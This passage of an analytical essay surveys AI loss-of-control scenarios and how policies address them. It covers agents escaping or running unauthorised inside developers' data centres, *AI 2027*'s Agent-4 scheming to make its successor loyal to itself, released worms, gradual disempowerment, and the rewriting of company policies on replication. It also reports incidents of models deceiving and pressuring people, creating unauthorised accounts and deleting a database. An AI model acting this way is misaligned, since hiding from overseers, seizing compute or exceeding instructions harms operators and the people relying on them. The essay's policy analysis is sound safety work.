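In the second story, the agent stays in its developer's data centres and runs there without permission. It has the weights, some of the best chips in the world and perhaps the code for the next model close at hand. METR found that small rogue deployments of this kind were plausible inside four AI companies. The agent doesn't have to pay rent or find badly defended machines, but it has to hide from the people who own the data centres and can cut the power. Some of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing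 frontier AI risk* (2026) are relevant to this danger, such as isolated environments during research and close monitoring of models that staff use internally.

### Runaway improvement in one company

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known account of the third version. It is a forecast written as a story, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and each generation of agents helps build the next. By the autumn of 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 are making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

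Agent-4 does not share its developers' goals, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of to the company. The story assumes that Agent-4 can solve Salib's problem before people do. After OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of the plan, the story has two endings. In one, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-5 wins the government's trust, a robot economy grows under its direction, and around 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds successors whose reasoning people can read.

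The pace is the easiest part to doubt, because it requires returns to research high enough to keep progress accelerating and few serious shortages of chips for experiments. But the story could unfold more slowly. It requires a misaligned system that does most of the research and a company unwilling to stop, and neither has to appear in 2027.

### Worms that people release

Air and colleagues separate an agent that copies itself on its own initiative from a worm that somebody releases on purpose. They think states and criminals both have reasons to release such a worm, for espionage, sabotage or money, and that doing so is already cheap. The larger model in their trials ran on two chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and the smaller ones ran on a single chip at $1 to $2. A model's refusals offer little protection, because anyone who holds the weights can train them away.

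They also worry about speed. Each replication in their trials took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 estimate they cite. The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because a worm that moves 119 gigabytes at every hop is more conspicuous than most intruders, who try to avoid notice. Still, this version of the scenario faces fewer obstacles than the first, because it requires no explanation of the machine's goals and the weights are free to download.

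### Gradual disempowerment

In the fifth version, no machine seizes power or resources. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they have depended on people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in all of these roles, that dependence weakens.

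A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content, because their work funds it. A government that draws its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to do so, much as some oil states have invested little in their people. Citizens can still vote, but the companies can lobby with AI, and the news voters read may also come from AI. Kulveit and colleagues think losses of influence in one area would speed up losses in the others, until people could no longer reverse the process.

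People could pass laws to prevent this while they still have the votes, and perhaps they will. But somebody chose each step for a good reason, such as lower prices or better medical care, and a country that declines to take a step may fall behind one that takes it.

There is some evidence for the very first steps towards the disempowerment of humanity. Bengio and colleagues report that three months after clinicians began using AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6 per cent. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. Bollinger and colleagues heard something similar in interviews with 14 specialists: as agents prove useful, the people in charge review their work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and end up giving away authority they never meant to give. These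 findings are still far from disempowerment, and a hospital that noticed the drop could have its doctors practise without AI.

### Which version needs what

The table shows what the machines themselves must provide in each story. If an item is marked "Not needed", the story still works when people provide it or when nobody does.

| Version | Copying | Improvement | Autonomy | Motive | Supply | Persistence |
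|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that escape and spread | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Agents that run unauthorised inside their developer | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Runaway self-improvement in a company | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Worms that people release | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
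| Gradual disempowerment | Not needed | Helpful | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Several entries in the table are open to dispute. For example, a worm's author instructs it to spread, and on a looser reading that instruction is a motive. The table has "not needed" because the machine's own inclinations hardly matter here. At most, they could make it refuse, and its author can remove the refusals.

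Inside a developer, copying is helpful but not necessary, because a single unauthorised agent that secretly keeps working after its task should have ended is already a rogue deployment. To add another, it can use the developer's own software to start a new instance of a model that is already loaded, which is far easier than moving weights to an outside computer. The agent does need a supply of computing power, but only in the mildest sense, since it has to get hold of chips that its developer meant for something else. A developer that accounted for every chip could therefore stop it.

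The motive entry for runaway self-improvement is the hardest to settle. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's ambition drives the research, so it would accelerate even if the AI systems had no goals of their own. Fast research alone is not loss of control, but in this story it leads to a takeover because Agent-4 has its own goals. Without those goals, the likelier dangers are that a few executives control an extremely powerful system, or that everyone comes to depend on it, as in the fifth version.

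*AI 2027* also illustrates why persistence is needed there. Agent-4 is equally capable and equally misaligned in both endings, and people survive in the one where they switch it off. In gradual disempowerment, persistence has the weaker sense illustrated by the delivery company, where the off switch works but using it would cause losses nobody could accept. Improvement is helpful but not necessary in that version, because human developers can keep making AI more capable without its help.

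### What counts as losing control

The definitions differ mainly in how severe the loss of control must be. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025), which the European Commission published to help companies comply with the AI Act, covers the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they could later regain control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, points out that loss of control has arguably already happened under the Code's definition, for instance when a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing.

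Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as anything can be, such as human extinction.

They reached these by reading 130 works. Forty scenarios in those works fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They set the line between deviation and the rest at $1.4 billion in damage, based on a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack, adjusted for inflation. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion in damage, more than 20 times the threshold. Four end in extinction, which they value at $550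 trillion.

In principle, the degrees depend on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). In practice, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes of their graph, because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately. This matters more for self-replication than for most dangers, because a replicator running on hijacked television boxes might be nearly impossible to remove and still do little damage. The method cannot represent that combination of high persistence and low severity.

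The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed warning signs of an attack. It defines loss of control as a state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It mentions self-improvement only as a concern under drift, and copying only in its examples.

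The institute's warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, when control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. Level 1 is for signs that appear only in research, Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 4 includes cases that combine three or more indicators. These criteria can conflict, so an official could defend rating the July 2026 incident at Level 1, 2 or 4. Mythos 5 deceived people, pressured a maintainer and created unauthorised accounts, which arguably makes three indicators, but the incident happened during a test and did no harm.

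Applying the four definitions to three cases makes the differences clearer:

| Definition | An agent deletes a database against instructions, and backups restore it | A worm that its author cannot stop survives on thousands of devices but does little damage | People depend on AI too heavily to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Yes, if removing it is extremely costly | A separate, passive kind |
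| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | No clear place | Outside their scope |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No | Yes | Arguably |

A government that adopted the first definition would receive reports of loss of control every week, while under the second its first report might come too late to act on. The three degrees are useful because they let officials take small failures seriously without describing them in the same terms as extinction.

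Stix and colleagues also argue that policy need not wait for agreement about machines' goals. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a disaster if something sets it off. Misaligned goals could set it off, but so could an ordinary malfunction, and Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone can rule out malfunctions in advance. They advise limiting where systems work, which tools they have and what they may do without approval. These limits would help against the second version of the scenario and probably the fifth, but they would do little against a worm, because its author has no interest in limiting it.

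### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues studied only active loss of control by power-seeking systems, so their verdict of "weakly plausible" does not cover gradual disempowerment. The verdict reflects the highest grade that any of the eight properties received. It does not rate the scenario as a whole, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together.

Each grade depends on whether a study measured the property it meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study that fails badly on any of these criteria is considered speculative, whatever it found. One that gets mostly "proceed with caution" ratings makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the result supports the property or counts against it.

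Six properties were graded weakly plausible: strategic deception, exploiting flaws in a reward, agency, learning the wrong goal, persuasion and self-preservation. Replication was graded speculative. Situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, was graded weakly implausible because the most careful study found evidence against it. That grade looks out of date, because newer models often recognise when they are being tested. It was also the least stable grade, since stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring "weakly plausible".

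"Weakly plausible" means roughly that several studies point towards the danger but none is good enough to rely on. It doesn't mean that the danger is unlikely or that it has been scientifically confirmed. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and still found support for nothing stronger than "weakly plausible". They nevertheless reject inaction, because researchers could get better evidence for many of the properties and a loss of control might be permanent. They recommend outside testing and incident reporting, which would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small.

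### From Asilomar to the EU Code

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in California in January 2017. The twenty-second of the 23 principles concerns AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves repeatedly, in ways that could quickly raise their quality or quantity. It calls for strict safety and control measures for such systems but does not forbid them. The word "designed" suggests that its drafters were thinking of machines built for this purpose.

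In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, in a statement that Geoffrey Hinton also signed. The first was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule covers an AI building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies of itself.

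This red line, which the title of the Fudan group's 2024 paper refers to, covers what a system can do as well as what it does. On a strict reading, any open-weight model that can copy itself has crossed it, including Qwen3.6-27B, regardless of how the model behaves. The AI research now under way at OpenAI has not obviously crossed it, because people approve and direct the work. Yet that research seems more dangerous than a model's ability to copy itself, which suggests that approval is too weak a test for self-improvement, since managers can approve a research programme they no longer understand.

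The preamble to the EU's AI Act (2024) lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible risks of general-purpose AI. The EU's Code of Practice makes loss of control one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and reduce, and it lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources. A company that follows the Code may therefore build a model that can copy itself, as long as it has assessed the risk and reduced it to a level it can justify.

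American laws and bills mostly name the outcome, loss of control. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify and report. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. The federal bill's definition is broad enough to cover any system that operates beyond its intended scope, which could include a navigation app that does so by accident.

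### How replication left the company policies

AI companies included replication in their safety policies early and later removed much of it. In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made autonomous replication one of the triggers for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security and deployment safeguards. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, in October 2024, changed replication to a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, in February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

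Anthropic's public log of policy changes contains no specific reason for the removal. Anthropic (2026) explained the version 3.0 rewrite only in general terms, as an effort to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. The 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, suggests more clearly what took replication's place, since one of its two key thresholds was the ability to carry out complex AI research independently.

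A critic of the 2024 version complained that the original policy had aimed at containment, which includes stopping a model from stealing its own weights, whereas the new one dealt only with security against theft by others. The research centre GovAI was more sympathetic to the later rewrite. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the rewrite as a whole, but it hardly explains why replication in particular was dropped, since testing for it is not especially burdensome.

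OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the single category of model autonomy into three. Self-improvement became a "tracked" category, with thresholds that can hold up a release or stop development. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research" categories, which OpenAI studies but does not use to hold up releases. OpenAI's reason was that the threat models for these two were "not yet sufficiently mature", though it wrote that they might qualify as tracked categories later.

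A tracked risk has to meet five criteria: a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, an ability that existing tools do not already provide, and damage that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Replication met the measurement criterion poorly in April 2025, but it meets it much better now because Palisade and others have published tests with clear success rates. It still meets the severity criterion poorly, because nobody has shown how a population of small models on weak hardware would cause harm on that scale.

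In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to defending only against moves that one can describe in detail, especially where autonomous replication is concerned. The objection has some merit, since a system that outwits its developers will presumably do so in a way they did not describe. But a company can't write a safeguard against a threat it can't specify, and the criticism would be stronger if it came with a test that OpenAI could apply.

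A less noticed problem is that OpenAI counts replication only if it leads to severe harm *without* abilities from the tracked categories, one of which is cybersecurity. The replicators of 2026 mostly spread by breaking into computers, so they fall under cybersecurity instead. The replication category then covers only agents that spread by renting machines, which none has done. It could stay empty for years while replication improves, though this is not necessarily a gap in protection, because the cybersecurity thresholds have practical effect.

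### The thresholds for automated research

Both companies now put more weight on self-improvement than on copying. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", if it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then requires stronger security. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it is a research agent better than any human scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

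Anthropic's policy sets a lower threshold, which is met if AI has compressed two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the log of changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that this means doubling the growth of AI capabilities overall, not just researchers' productivity, a distinction that readers had found unclear. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips, so their productivity can double without progress doubling.

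In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the previous version of the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The finding in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier does not settle whether it has crossed the current threshold, because the threshold uses a different starting point and the policy counts only progress that AI causes.

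*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay posted online, makes three complaints about OpenAI's Critical threshold. The first is that the threshold is too permissive, because it requires a fivefold acceleration while Anthropic requires a twofold one. The second is that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the GPT-5.5 documentation listed no outside evaluators. The third is that nobody has defined a "generation" of improvement or said how many months "several" is.

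As a replacement, the essay proposes stopping when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly 12 times the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach the threshold in about 13 months, around the end of 2027 and a little before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The threshold is measurable, but it is based mostly on self-contained software tasks. A company could pass it while its research was still limited by a shortage of chips, or speed up its research a great deal before reaching it.

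The complaint about self-certification seems to me the most serious of the three. Even a precise threshold is little use if only the company knows the measured result, whereas outsiders can argue about a vague one if they can see the evidence.

Events in 2026 put pressure on a different threshold, the one for cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, AI safety experts argued that the models might already be in a category that OpenAI's policy treats as too dangerous to continue with, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. New monitoring was adding about 20 per cent to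 the computing bill. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December, so it is not yet clear how replication will fit into it.

In the newest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would apply to runaway self-improvement whether a company, a government or a machine was behind it. It would not cover a small model that copies itself from one neglected computer to the next, or prevent people from handing over their decisions to systems that stay within the limit.
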